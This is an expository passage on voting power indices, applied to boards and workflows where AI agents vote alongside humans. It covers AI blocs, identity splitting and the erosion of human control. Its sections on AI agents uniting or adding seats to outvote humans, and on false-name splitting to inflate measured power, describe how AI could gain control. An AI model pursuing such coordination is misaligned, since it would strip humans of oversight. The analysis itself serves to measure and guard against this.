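Leech proved that the Banzhaf measure requires only that the players' probabilities of voting yes are independent and that each player's probability averages one half. The measure therefore fits a body in which some members usually have firm views and others are usually undecided, provided that each member is as likely to vote yes as no on average across issues. The Shapley–Shubik index needs the stronger assumption that every value of the players' common probability is equally likely.

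Under homogeneity, the number of yes votes among the other eight members of the nine-seat board is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, so the chance of a four–four split is 1/9, or about 0.11. Under independence, the votes tend to balance out, and the chance rises to 0.27. Homogeneity suits questions on which everyone responds to the same evidence, so that nearly everyone supports some proposals and almost no one supports others. Neither model describes a board on which the AI agents share a tendency that the humans lack.

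Felsenthal and Machover accept that Straffin's derivation turns the Shapley–Shubik index into a measure of influence, but object that the index is no longer truly a priori, because the derivation assumes that voters behave like clones. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel, 2018) gives the index a broader basis. Suppose members vote one at a time in a random order, each choosing yes or no. The pivotal member is the one whose vote settles the result, either by completing the required majority or by making it impossible. A member's chance of being pivotal equals the Shapley–Shubik index as long as the votes are *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of a pattern of votes depends on how many members vote yes and not on which ones do.

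Exchangeable votes can be dependent or independent, and the independent coin tosses of the Banzhaf model are one case. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index can therefore be interpreted as its chance of settling a roll call even under that model's assumptions. This interpretation fails if the four agents agree with one another more often than they agree with the humans, because the votes are then not exchangeable.

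### Absolute figures and shares

Suppose three humans must agree unanimously to pass a motion, and an AI agent attends without a vote. Each human's vote decides the result when the other two say yes, which happens one time in four. The organisation then gives the agent a vote and requires three votes out of four. Now each human's vote decides the result when exactly two of the other three say yes, which happens three times in eight. Each human's absolute Banzhaf measure therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but their normalised index falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

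Felsenthal and Machover use these two voting rules to illustrate a common mistake, which they admit to having made themselves. A voter's normalised index is a share of a total that can differ between rules, but researchers compared the index under two rules and concluded that the voter had more power where it was higher. In the example, each human can change the result more often after the agent is admitted, but someone who looked only at the shares would report that the humans had lost influence.

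A share is enough to show who has more power within one body under one rule. Comparing two rules, two bodies, or the same body before and after it admits AI agents also requires an absolute figure. A Shapley–Shubik share is also appropriate if the winners divide a fixed prize, such as a bonus pool or an allocation of computing time.

A drawback of absolute measures is that their sum cannot be read as a share. On the nine-seat board, the nine measures sum to about 2.46. The sum can exceed 1 because several members can be decisive at once. For example, when a motion passes by five votes to four, each of the five supporters could have defeated it by voting against it.

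### One large player and many small ones

The choice of index matters most when one player holds a large block and many others each hold very little. In the limiting case, which game theorists call an *oceanic game*, the small voters are so numerous that each one's vote is negligible. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* reports striking differences between the two indices as the number of small voters grows.

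Suppose an AI-run fund holds a share w of the votes, below one half, and a motion needs half of all votes. To find the fund's Shapley–Shubik index, let the voters arrive in a random order, and let t be the fraction of the small voters who arrive before the fund. Since the fund's place in the order is random, t is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The small voters hold 1 − w of the votes between them, so t(1 − w) of the votes are already in place. The fund is pivotal if these votes fall short of one half without it and reach one half with it:

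t(1 − w) < 1/2 ≤ t(1 − w) + w

Solving for t gives

(1/2 − w)/(1 − w) ≤ t < (1/2)/(1 − w)

Because w is below one half, this whole range lies between 0 and 1, so the fund's index is the length of the range, w/(1 − w). With 30 per cent of the votes, the fund is pivotal when t is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and its index is 0.3/0.7, or about 43 per cent.

The Banzhaf measure treats each small voter's choice as a coin toss. With enough small voters, almost exactly half vote yes, which supplies about 35 per cent of all votes. The fund's 30 per cent then nearly always decides the result, since the yes total is about 65 per cent with the fund and 35 per cent without it. The difference between the two indices already appears when the other 70 per cent is divided equally among 10 or 100 voters and a proposal needs more than half of all votes to pass.

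| Small voters | Fund's Shapley–Shubik index | Fund's absolute Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 0.426 | Above 0.9999 |
| Without limit | 0.429 | 1 |

Raising the threshold to two thirds reverses the Banzhaf result. The small voters' coin tosses still produce about 35 per cent of all votes in favour, and the fund can raise that to only 65 per cent, so its absolute Banzhaf measure approaches zero. Its Shapley–Shubik index stays at 43 per cent. The Banzhaf measure is very sensitive to the threshold here because the coin tosses make the small voters' combined vote almost certain to be near 35 per cent. If 80 per cent of them favoured a motion, they would supply 56 per cent of all votes and could pass it under majority rule against the fund's wishes.

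### A test on British companies

*An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) tested the indices on shareholdings, where there is some independent evidence about who has control. The sample was 444 large British companies without a majority shareholder. For each company, Leech had data on every holding above 0.25 per cent in 1985 or 1986. These holdings covered between 19 and 99 per cent of the votes, with a median of 66 per cent.

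To deal with the missing holdings, Leech computed each index under two extreme assumptions. In the concentrated case, the remaining shares are held in blocks of 0.25 per cent, the largest size that the data would have left out. In the dispersed case, they are spread among a very large number of holders with tiny stakes. In both cases, a motion needed half the votes to pass.

The criteria came from people who had studied or worked with corporate control. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who studied large American corporations in 1932, put the usual dividing line for working control at about 20 per cent of the votes. The London Stock Exchange's listing rules defined a controlling shareholding as 30 per cent or more. From such evidence Leech derived six requirements:

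1. The largest shareholder's index should vary as voting weights vary.
2. It should rise with that shareholder's own holding and will probably fall as the second-largest holding grows.
3. It should almost always be close to 1 when the largest holding is above 30 per cent.
4. It should often be close to 1 when the holding is between 20 and 30 per cent.
5. It should sometimes be close to 1 between 15 and 20 per cent.
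6. It should virtually never be close to 1 below 15 per cent.

The Banzhaf figures are normalised, and where two figures appear, the concentrated case comes before the dispersed one.

| Largest holding | Companies | Median Shapley–Shubik index | Median Banzhaf index | Companies with a Banzhaf index above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 0.72 | 1 / 1 | 18 / 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0.50 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 11 / 14 |
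| 20–30% | 85 | 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 4 / 10 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0 / 3 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0 / 0 |

Among the companies whose largest holding was between 30 and 40 per cent, the Shapley–Shubik index never rose much above 0.6. Leech concluded that the index seriously understates the power of large shareholders and should be rejected as an empirical measure, while the results gave no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

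Comparing two companies shows how the indices differ. At Sun Life the largest shareholder had 22 per cent and the next had 3.5 per cent, while at Liberty the two largest had almost 23 per cent each. One would expect the largest shareholder to be far stronger at Sun Life, and the Banzhaf index is 0.98 there and 0.20 at Liberty in the concentrated case. The Shapley–Shubik index is nearly the same for both, at 0.28 for Sun Life and 0.25 for Liberty.

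One defense of the Shapley–Shubik index is that Leech's test did not assess how well it predicts shares of a prize. Leech deliberately excluded decisions about dividing profits among shareholders and treated the results of a vote as affecting all of them, so the test concerned influence over policy, which the Banzhaf index is meant to measure.

The evidence about control may also agree with the Banzhaf figures for a reason the index does not model. Berle and Means defined working control partly by a shareholder's ability to collect proxies, or authority to vote, from scattered owners. In the Banzhaf model, the largest shareholder dominates because the other owners' votes cancel out. Both mechanisms give a 30 per cent shareholder a great deal of power, so expert opinion about who has control is not enough to show which mechanism is responsible.

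The Shapley–Shubik index is also less sensitive to assumptions about missing data. At Berisford, the largest shareholder held 5.8 per cent and had a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.061 whether the unrecorded holdings were assumed to be concentrated or dispersed. Its Banzhaf index was 0.08 if they were concentrated and 0.53 if they were dispersed. This difference matters for an analyst who can identify the main AI agents in a market but not the thousands of small participants.

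Leech repeats Coleman's objection that the Shapley–Shubik formula gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, for no clear reason. On the nine-seat board, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/9 and each coalition of four has a weight of 1/630. But there are 70 coalitions of four and only one empty coalition, so each size has the same total weight. Whether giving each size equal weight is more realistic than coin tossing depends on the electorate. With a million independent coin tosses, the yes vote would almost always be within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%, and few real electorates are that evenly divided on every question.

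### Computing the indices for many players

The direct method enumerates every coalition of the other players and checks whether player i has a swing in each. This takes 256 checks for a member of the nine-seat board and about 537 million with 30 players. With 60 players, a computer making a billion checks a second would need about 18 years. The Shapley–Shubik index does not require listing all n! orders, because the formula already counts the orders for each coalition.

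If the game is a weighted vote with whole-number weights, *generating functions* avoid most of this work. For every player j other than i, one writes the factor 1 + x^wⱼ, where wⱼ is that player's number of votes, and multiplies the factors together. For the AI-run fund with 50 votes, the other players give

(1 + x⁴⁹)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x⁴⁹ + x⁵⁰

Each term stands for a coalition, and its exponent is the coalition's number of votes. With 51 votes needed, the fund turns any coalition holding between 1 and 50 votes into a winning one. Three terms have exponents in that range, so the fund has three swings. In larger games, many coalitions have the same number of votes, and the multiplication combines them into a single term whose coefficient is the number of such coalitions. A second variable can track the number of members in each coalition, which the Shapley–Shubik weights require.

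With 1,000 players and 10,000 votes in all, counting one player's Banzhaf swings takes about 10 million additions. This method does not work for workflows where winning depends on who has which skills or access rights, unless those requirements can be expressed as votes.

*Random sampling* works for any game as long as one can check whether a given coalition wins. To estimate the absolute Banzhaf measure, a computer tosses a coin for every other player and records whether i's vote would decide the result. To estimate the Shapley–Shubik index, it puts the players in a random order and records who is pivotal. The estimate is the fraction of draws in which i is decisive or pivotal. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the error. After m independent draws, the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). To keep this probability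 below δ, one needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 18,445 draws are enough to keep the error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many. The formula does not include the number of players, although each draw takes longer when there are more players. The same draws can be used to estimate every player's index. Dividing δ by 1,000 gives 95 per cent confidence that the estimates for 1,000 players are all within 0.01 of the true values, and raises the number of draws needed only to 52,984.

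An error of 0.01 is useless for an individual AI agent whose true index is 0.0001. But to estimate the combined Shapley–Shubik index of 5,000 such agents voting separately, one can record the fraction of random orders in which any of them is pivotal. Because this is a single fraction, 18,445 random orders again give it to within 0.01.

Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *InfluenceNet*, trained neural networks to predict both indices from a description of the game. Each game was a list of rules, each with a value. A rule names agents who must be in the coalition and agents who must not. This format covers more than weighted votes because it can represent an agent whose presence prevents a result. The researchers generated games with 10, 20 and 50 agents and got their best results with datasets of 200,000 examples. They estimated each game's indices from 10,000 random samples and used these estimates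 as training labels.

They report that training a model took 8 minutes, while sampling took 15 minutes for games with 10 agents and 50 minutes for games with 50. However, the training labels come from that same sampling, so the network saves no time on the games used to train it. The labels are also only estimates. In a yes/no game, an estimate from 10,000 draws has a 95 per cent error bound of about 0.014.

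Average errors were low, and lower for 50 agents than for 10. Kempinski and Kachman suggest that larger games may contain more regular patterns for a network to learn. Another possible reason is that individual indices tend to be smaller in larger games, which leaves less room for absolute error. The models were less accurate when the number of agents or the density of the rules differed from their training data. Direct sampling is therefore simpler for a single workplace or market, and it comes with an error bound. A trained network could be worth the effort for an analyst who has to recompute the indices for thousands of similar games, for example each time an organisation changes its agents' access rights.

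## Measuring the AI population as a group

The four AI agents on the nine-seat board each have a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/9, so their indices sum to 4/9, or 0.44. This is the chance that the pivotal member is an AI agent when all nine members join in random order. If the agents always vote together instead of separately, they are a single player in a different game, and the sum does not give that player's power. The agents' absolute Banzhaf measures sum to 1.09, which cannot be a share of control because it is greater than 1.

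### Four votes cast together

Suppose the agents form a bloc with four votes. The board now has six players, and a motion passes if the bloc and at least one human support it, or if all five humans do.

In a random order, the bloc is equally likely to arrive after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 humans. If it arrives first, its four votes are not enough, and if it arrives last, the humans have already won. It is pivotal in the other four positions, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 4/6, or 0.67. The humans share the remaining third equally, so each has 1/15.

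For the Banzhaf measure, the five humans can vote in 32 ways, and the bloc decides the result in the 30 where they disagree. The bloc's absolute measure is therefore 30/32, or 0.94. A human decides the result only when the bloc votes one way and the other four humans all vote the opposite way. This happens in 2 of the 32 ways the other voters can vote, so each human's measure is 0.06. The bloc has 30 swings and the humans have 10 in total, so the bloc's normalised share is 30/40, or 0.75.

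| Measure | Four agents voting separately | AI bloc | Each human, agents separate | Each human, agents in a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.44 in total | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.44 in total | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | 0.27 each | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

If the five humans also form a bloc, they can pass or defeat any motion by themselves. The AI bloc then has no swings and scores zero on every measure, although it still has four of the nine votes.

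The humans can also reduce the AI bloc's power by partly uniting. Suppose they form m groups that each vote as one. Whatever their sizes, the AI bloc decides the result unless all m groups vote the same way. Its Shapley–Shubik index is therefore (m − 1)/(m + 1), and its absolute Banzhaf measure is 1 − 2/2ᵐ.

| Separate human groups | AI bloc's Shapley–Shubik index | AI bloc's absolute Banzhaf measure |
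|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In *Annexations and Alliances*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) distinguish annexed blocs, which one player imposes on others, from alliances, which players form voluntarily. An operator who dictates the votes of four agents has annexed them and holds all the bloc's power. In an alliance, each member's power depends on both the bloc's power and how the members decide its vote.

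*The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting* (Leech, 2002) describes James Coleman's 1973 method, which multiplies a member's power within the group by the group's power in the larger body. Suppose the AI bloc votes yes when at least three of its four agents favour a motion. An agent decides the bloc's vote when exactly two of the other three are in favour, which has a probability of 3/8. The bloc decides the board's vote with a probability of 15/16. Each agent's power is the product, about 0.35, compared with 0.27 when it votes separately. All four agents therefore gain from the alliance, even though the bloc's power of 0.94 is lower than the sum of their separate powers.

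The humans have an even stronger reason to ally. If they settle their joint vote by majority, each human has a 6/16 probability of deciding that vote, and the joint vote always decides the board's vote. Each human's power therefore rises from 0.06 to 0.375, which is also higher than when nobody belonged to a bloc.

### Power between groups and within them

Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value in 1977 to players who belong to groups. The *Owen value* considers only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another, with no outsider between them. In a yes/no vote, a player's score is the share of these orders in which that player is pivotal. Let g be the number of groups and b the size of player i's group. Let R be the set of other groups that have already arrived, r their number, and Q all their members. Let S be the set of s members of i's own group who have arrived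 before i. The value is then

Owᵢ = Σ_R Σ_S [r!(g − r − 1)! / g!] × [s!(b − s − 1)! / b!] × [v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S)]

The first bracket is the Shapley weight for the order of the groups, and the second is the Shapley weight for the order within i's group.

Suppose the four agents form one group and each human is a group alone. If one human arrives before the agents, the fourth agent to arrive is pivotal. If two humans arrive first, the third agent is pivotal. With three humans it is the second agent, and with four it is the first. Each of these four cases has a probability of 1/6, and in each case a given agent has a 1/4 chance of being pivotal. The agent's Owen value is therefore 4 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/6.

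The four values add up to 2/3, the index of the AI bloc. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) sets out the general rule that a group's total Owen value equals its Shapley value in the game played between groups. If the humans also form a group, each human has an Owen value of 1/5 and each agent has 0.

One of Owen's axioms, *symmetry between groups*, requires two groups with interchangeable roles to receive the same total. A group of a thousand copies of an agent therefore gets no more than a single human whose role is interchangeable with the group's. He and colleagues show that a weaker requirement is enough if one adds an axiom about when payoffs stay the same across games. Under the weaker requirement, two groups must receive equal totals only when no member of either group adds anything to a coalition unless it includes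 every member of the other group.

The Owen value is suitable for working out how a group would divide a prize, but it is harder to defend as a measure of each member's influence. In the example it divides the bloc's index by four, and Leech and Leech (2006) argue that the Shapley–Shubik index per head is inappropriate for voting blocs. Unlike the Owen value, Coleman's product accounts for how the bloc makes its decision.

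### Power to act, to prevent and to initiate

Coleman's measures are useful when a body needs more than a simple majority. If n players can vote in 2ⁿ ways and W of these pass a motion, the body's *power to act* is A = W/2ⁿ. If player i has hᵢ swings, its power to prevent action is Pᵢ = hᵢ/W and its power to initiate action is Iᵢ = hᵢ/(2ⁿ − W). Leech shows how they relate to the absolute Banzhaf measure:

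βᵢ′ = 2PᵢA = 2Iᵢ(1 − A)

When the board needs five votes, A is one half, so all three individual measures are equal. Suppose instead that it needs six and the agents vote as a bloc. The bloc and the five humans can vote in 64 ways, and a motion passes in the 26 where the bloc and at least two humans vote yes. None of those 26 motions would pass without the bloc, so its power to prevent action is 1. The bloc could have passed 26 of the 38 failed motions by switching to yes, so its power to initiate action is 26/38.

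| Six votes needed | Agents separate | Agents in a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Board's power to act | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| AI power to prevent | 0.43 for each agent | 1 for the bloc |
| AI power to initiate | 0.15 for each agent | 0.68 for the bloc |
| Each human's power to prevent | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Each human's power to initiate | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The bloc makes the board more likely to act, but it reduces each human's ability to start and to stop action. Its effect on the board depends on the agents' internal rule. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that coalitions can raise or lower an organisation's power, depending on how restrictive their internal rules are. The figures above assume that the bloc is equally likely to vote yes or no. If it votes yes only when all four agents independently favour a motion, the board's power to act falls to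 0.05. If any one agent can commit the bloc to yes, the board's power rises to 0.76.

A group can also hold a veto and have very little power to get anything done. The United States insisted on special majorities at the International Monetary Fund so that it could block major decisions. John Maynard Keynes objected that this rule would also limit the changes the United States could make. Leech's calculations support him. When a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, every measure of power is close to zero for the five largest members, except the United States' power to prevent action, which is total. Anyone reporting that AI agents hold a veto should therefore also report their power to initiate action.

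*The Coleman-Shapley-Index* uses the Shapley value to divide a body's power to act among its members. A board of nine separate voters who need six votes has a power to act of 0.254, so each member's share is one ninth of that, or 0.028. Unlike Shapley–Shubik scores, these shares do not have a fixed total, so every member's share can fall when the voting rule becomes stricter.

### Redundant copies

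Group totals have a different problem in the payment workflow, where one human approves and any one of several identical AI workers prepares. The workers' combined share falls as more of them are added. With m workers, the human is pivotal unless they come first in the ordering, so the human's Shapley-Shubik index is m/(m + 1) and the workers share the remaining 1/(m + 1). Their combined share falls from one half with one worker to one eleventh with ten, when each worker has 1/110. Their combined normalised Banzhaf share falls even faster, to about 0.01 with ten workers.

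If the workers count as one player, both that player and the human are necessary, so each has an index of one half for any m.

*Harsanyi dividends* explain the difference. Harsanyi defined a coalition's dividend as the part of its worth that its smaller coalitions do not already account for:

Δ(S) = v(S) − the sum of Δ(T) over all smaller coalitions T contained in S

In a group of one human and two workers, no one can make a payment alone, so each member has a dividend of 0. The human can make a payment with either worker, so each of those pairs has a dividend of 1. All three together can still make only that payment, so their worth is 1, but the dividends of the two pairs already add up to 2. The dividend of the full coalition is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, which corrects for counting the same ability twice.

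The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the coalition's members. Each worker gets 1/2 from its pair with the human and −1/3 from the full coalition, or 1/6 in total. The human gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3, or 2/3. As a group, the workers receive half of each positive dividend but bear two thirds of the negative one. Adding workers creates more overlaps, and the workers bear most of the correction for them.

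Specialisation has the opposite effect. If three workers must each perform a different step before the human approves, only the full coalition has a dividend. The four players divide this dividend of 1 equally, so the workers have 3/4 in total, whereas three interchangeable workers would have 1/4 in total. But if one operator controls all three workers, that operator can stop every payment in either workflow and cannot make one without the human. Treating the workers as one player gives that player 1/2 in both cases.

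If three independent companies run the interchangeable workers, the lower total is reasonable. A single company can no longer stop payments by refusing, so the human has gained bargaining power. But if one company runs all three, adding copies gives the human no new power.

### Values for whole groups

We can also define a score directly for a set of players. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, compare three ways. The first adds the members' Shapley values, and the second merges the members into one player. The third, which they call the *Union Shapley value*, removes the members one by one and adds up the Shapley value each has when it is removed. The order of removal does not affect the total.

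When three interchangeable workers are removed one at a time, the first has an index of 1/12 just before it is removed, the second 1/6, and the third 1/2, for a total of 3/4. On the nine-seat board, the agents' total is 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6, or about 0.55, if the threshold stays at five votes as they leave.

The three methods differ only in how they weight the same dividends. If a coalition has t members and q of them belong to the group, adding gives the group q/t of the coalition's dividend. Merging gives it 1/(t − q + 1), and the union method gives it 1/t.

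| Group | Adding | Merging | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 interchangeable workers | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 interchangeable workers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 interchangeable workers | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 4 agents on the nine-seat board | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

As the number of workers grows, the group's score can fall towards 0, stay at one half or rise towards 1. The Union Shapley value measures the damage to the game if the whole group leaves. With ten workers, the group's Union Shapley value equals the human's, because payments stop if either the human or all the workers leave.

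Kępczyński and Skibski prefer the union method because adding and merging can fail to reflect how members of a group depend on each other. In their example, A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Removing A and C stops all production, but removing A and B stops only half of it. Adding and merging both give a score of 1 to the pair A and B and to the pair A and C. The union method gives the first pair one half and the second pair 1. The union method is therefore a good measure of how much a company would lose if it had to switch off a set of agents.

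However, the union scores of humans and AI agents are not shares of a whole. On the board, the five humans have a union score of 0.75, so the two groups' scores sum to 1.29. Scores from merging each group separately do not sum to 1 either. The humans score 1 when only they are merged, and the agents score 0.67 when only they are merged. *The Shapley group value* (2014) points out that merging a different group of two or more players produces a different game each time. To compare humans with agents as shares of control, an analyst has to assign every player to a group first and then compute both scores in the resulting game.

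### Merging and splitting identities

An AI operator can often choose how many accounts its agents use. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies what happens when a player divides its votes among several identities. Suppose three players have two votes each, so each has an index of one third, and one splits into two players with one vote each.

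| Votes needed | Shapley–Shubik before | Both identities after | Normalised Banzhaf before | Both identities after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If a proposal needs all six votes to pass, splitting adds another player whose consent is required. If it needs five, a coalition can win without one of the new identities but not without either of the other players.

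Splitting a player can also raise its total power on one index and lower it on the other. Suppose one player has two votes, four players have one vote each, and a motion needs five of the six votes. If the largest player splits into two one-vote players, its Shapley–Shubik total falls from 0.40 to 0.33, but its normalised Banzhaf total rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

Aziz and colleagues prove limits on these effects for a split into two identities, where n is the number of players before the split.

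| Index | Largest possible gain | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | The total becomes 2n/(n + 1) times as large | The total becomes 2/(n + 1) times as large |
| Normalised Banzhaf | The total at most doubles | The total is at least 1/n of its former size |

The three-player example reaches both Shapley–Shubik limits, with a gain of a half when six votes are needed and a loss of a half when five are. The payment workflow also reaches the lower limit. Replacing one worker with two interchangeable ones multiplies the AI share by 2/(n + 1), where n is 2, reducing it from 1/2 to 1/3. The upper Banzhaf limit is nearly attainable in large games, but Aziz and colleagues do not know whether the lower one is.

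Splitting a player in two can greatly reduce its measured Banzhaf power. Suppose one player has 200 votes, 99 others have one vote each, and a motion needs 150 votes. The large player decides every motion and has an index of 1. If it splits into two players with 100 votes each, their combined normalised share is only about 0.20. But an owner who directs both still decides every motion.

Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a split or merger would be profitable is NP-hard for both indices, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013) strengthens this result for the Shapley–Shubik index and the absolute Banzhaf measure. But this difficulty offers little protection in practice. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 players and tried every way of dividing a player's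 votes into two whole numbers. In more than 95 per cent of the games, at least one split increased the player's Shapley–Shubik total, although most splits reduced it.

When a player takes over another's votes, its Shapley–Shubik index never falls, but its normalised Banzhaf index can. In one example, the players have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and 11 votes are needed to win. If the largest player takes over one of the single votes, its normalised index falls from 0.478 to 0.472. The player has still gained influence, because its absolute Banzhaf measure rises from 0.516 to 0.531.

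A voluntary merger can look more attractive than it is. The usual test subtracts the members' separate Shapley–Shubik indices from the merged player's index. For the agents on the nine-seat board, the gain is 2/3 − 4/9, or 2/9. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, 2026) gives a five-player game in which two players would gain 1/6 by merging. However, the stronger of the two can complete, without help, any coalition of the other players that the weaker can complete. The stronger player therefore never needs the weaker one and has little reason to cooperate once voting has begun.

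The relation between agents on the nine-seat board is more balanced. If three of the other seven members vote yes, a motion needs both agents' votes to pass. If four vote yes, either agent's vote is enough. Each case can arise in 35 ways, so the agents are substitutes as often as they are partners. The gain from merging therefore comes from committing to a common vote, which gives the humans fewer chances to decide the result.

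### Choosing the groups

An analyst should group voters by who controls their votes rather than count each account as a player. For each kind of decision and period, agents should count as one player if a single operator, instruction or binding agreement determines how they all act, or if they are copies that always act the same way. Agents that can act differently should remain separate players, even if one developer made them. If they often but not always agree, the analyst should model that correlation instead of treating them as a bloc. The same rule should apply to humans, so five managers who must follow one owner's orders count as one player.

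With this rule, registering one agent under ten names does not change the result. The grouping may change between decisions. For example, four agents might have orders to vote together on the computing budget but be free to disagree about where to build an office.

The analyst often won't know who can direct whom, and should then report results under several groupings. Suppose two operators each run two of the board's agents.

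| Grouping, with five votes needed | AI share, Shapley–Shubik | AI share, normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| All nine members separate | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Each operator's two agents together, humans separate | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| All four agents together, humans separate | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| All four agents together, humans in groups of three and two | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All four agents together, all five humans together | 0 | 0 |

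Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings are not directly comparable, because each grouping defines a different game. Each row gives the AI share under a different assumption about who votes together, and the analyst should say which assumptions the evidence supports. The same caution applies to tracking the board over time. If an operator replaces four agents that already followed one instruction with a single agent holding four votes, the AI share should stay at 0.67, because control over the board has not changed. An analyst who had counted the old agents separately would report a jump from 0.44 to 0.67.

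## Counting humans and AI agents in the smallest deciding groups

A power index turns the list of winning coalitions into one score per player. An analyst can also count the humans and AI agents in the smallest winning coalitions on the list. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take this approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. In that theory, a coalition is *decisive* for a choice if its members get their way whenever they agree. On a board that votes yes or no, a coalition that is decisive for passing motions is a winning coalition.

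Moon and Boudreaux want to track how decision-making power shifts from humans to AI and identify the point beyond which the shift could become irreversible. They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions, and the composition of minimal coalitions.

### The metrics on the nine-seat board

If all nine members vote separately, any five form a minimal winning coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. Suppose an AI agent replaces one of the five humans.

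| Members of the coalition | Number with 5 humans and 4 agents | Number with 4 humans and 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 1 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 agent | 20 | 5 |
| 3 humans, 2 agents | 60 | 40 |
| 2 humans, 3 agents | 40 | 60 |
| 1 human, 4 agents | 5 | 20 |
| 5 agents | 0 | 1 |

The average number of humans in a minimal winning coalition falls from 2.8 to 2.2, and the agents' combined Shapley–Shubik index rises from 0.44 to 0.56. The humans lose their only all-human coalition, but most motions still depend on a mixture of humans and agents.

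The same replacement matters much more if the agents vote as a bloc. With four agents in the bloc, there are six minimal winning coalitions: the bloc with any one of the five humans, and the five humans together. If the fifth agent joins the bloc, the bloc can pass any motion alone, so it becomes the only minimal winning coalition and its Shapley–Shubik index rises from 0.67 to 1. If the fifth agent votes independently, the bloc's index stays at 0.67 and the new agent's is 0.07. An analyst could not distinguish these two cases from a list of who holds each seat.

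The size metric also depends on whether the analyst counts seats or players. Every coalition in the table has five seats, but if the bloc counts as one player, the smallest winning coalition shrinks from five players to two when the agents unite, and to one when they gain the fifth seat.

### Three ways to lose influence

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer humans take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power and change the composition of the deciding groups. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the human decision-makers. The board can illustrate the first two if the agents vote as a bloc and a motion needs a majority of members to pass.

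| Change | Humans | Agents | Votes needed | Minimal winning coalitions | AI bloc's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.67 |
| A human leaves | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| An agent joins | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| An agent replaces a human | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Either of the first two changes gives the bloc a veto, because the humans no longer have enough votes to pass a motion by themselves. The bloc still needs one human's vote to pass anything. Replacing a human with an agent combines both changes and lets the bloc pass motions without any human votes.

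If an agent controls the agenda by discarding proposals before the board sees them, the nine members still have the same 126 minimal winning coalitions. The agent's influence appears only if the model includes it as a player. Holler and Napel (2003) similarly say in *Local Monotonicity of Power* that traditional simple games cannot satisfactorily capture the power of agenda-setters in general.

### The end state

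Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state of agency erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In a simple game where M is the only minimal winning coalition, another coalition wins only if it includes every member of M. Each member of M therefore has a veto, and players outside M have no swings. If M has m members, each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/m and everyone else has zero. The bloc of five agents, counted as one player, meets this condition for the board's motions, with m equal to 1.

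However, the condition describes only how concentrated power is, so humans can meet it too. A company whose three human founders must all agree on everything has a single minimal winning coalition. So does the nine-seat board if motions need all nine votes, even though every human then has a veto. If AI agents that vote separately replaced all nine members, there would be 126 minimal winning coalitions and no humans in any of them. The number of minimal winning coalitions is therefore a poor measure of how close humans are to losing control unless the analyst also reports who belongs to each one.

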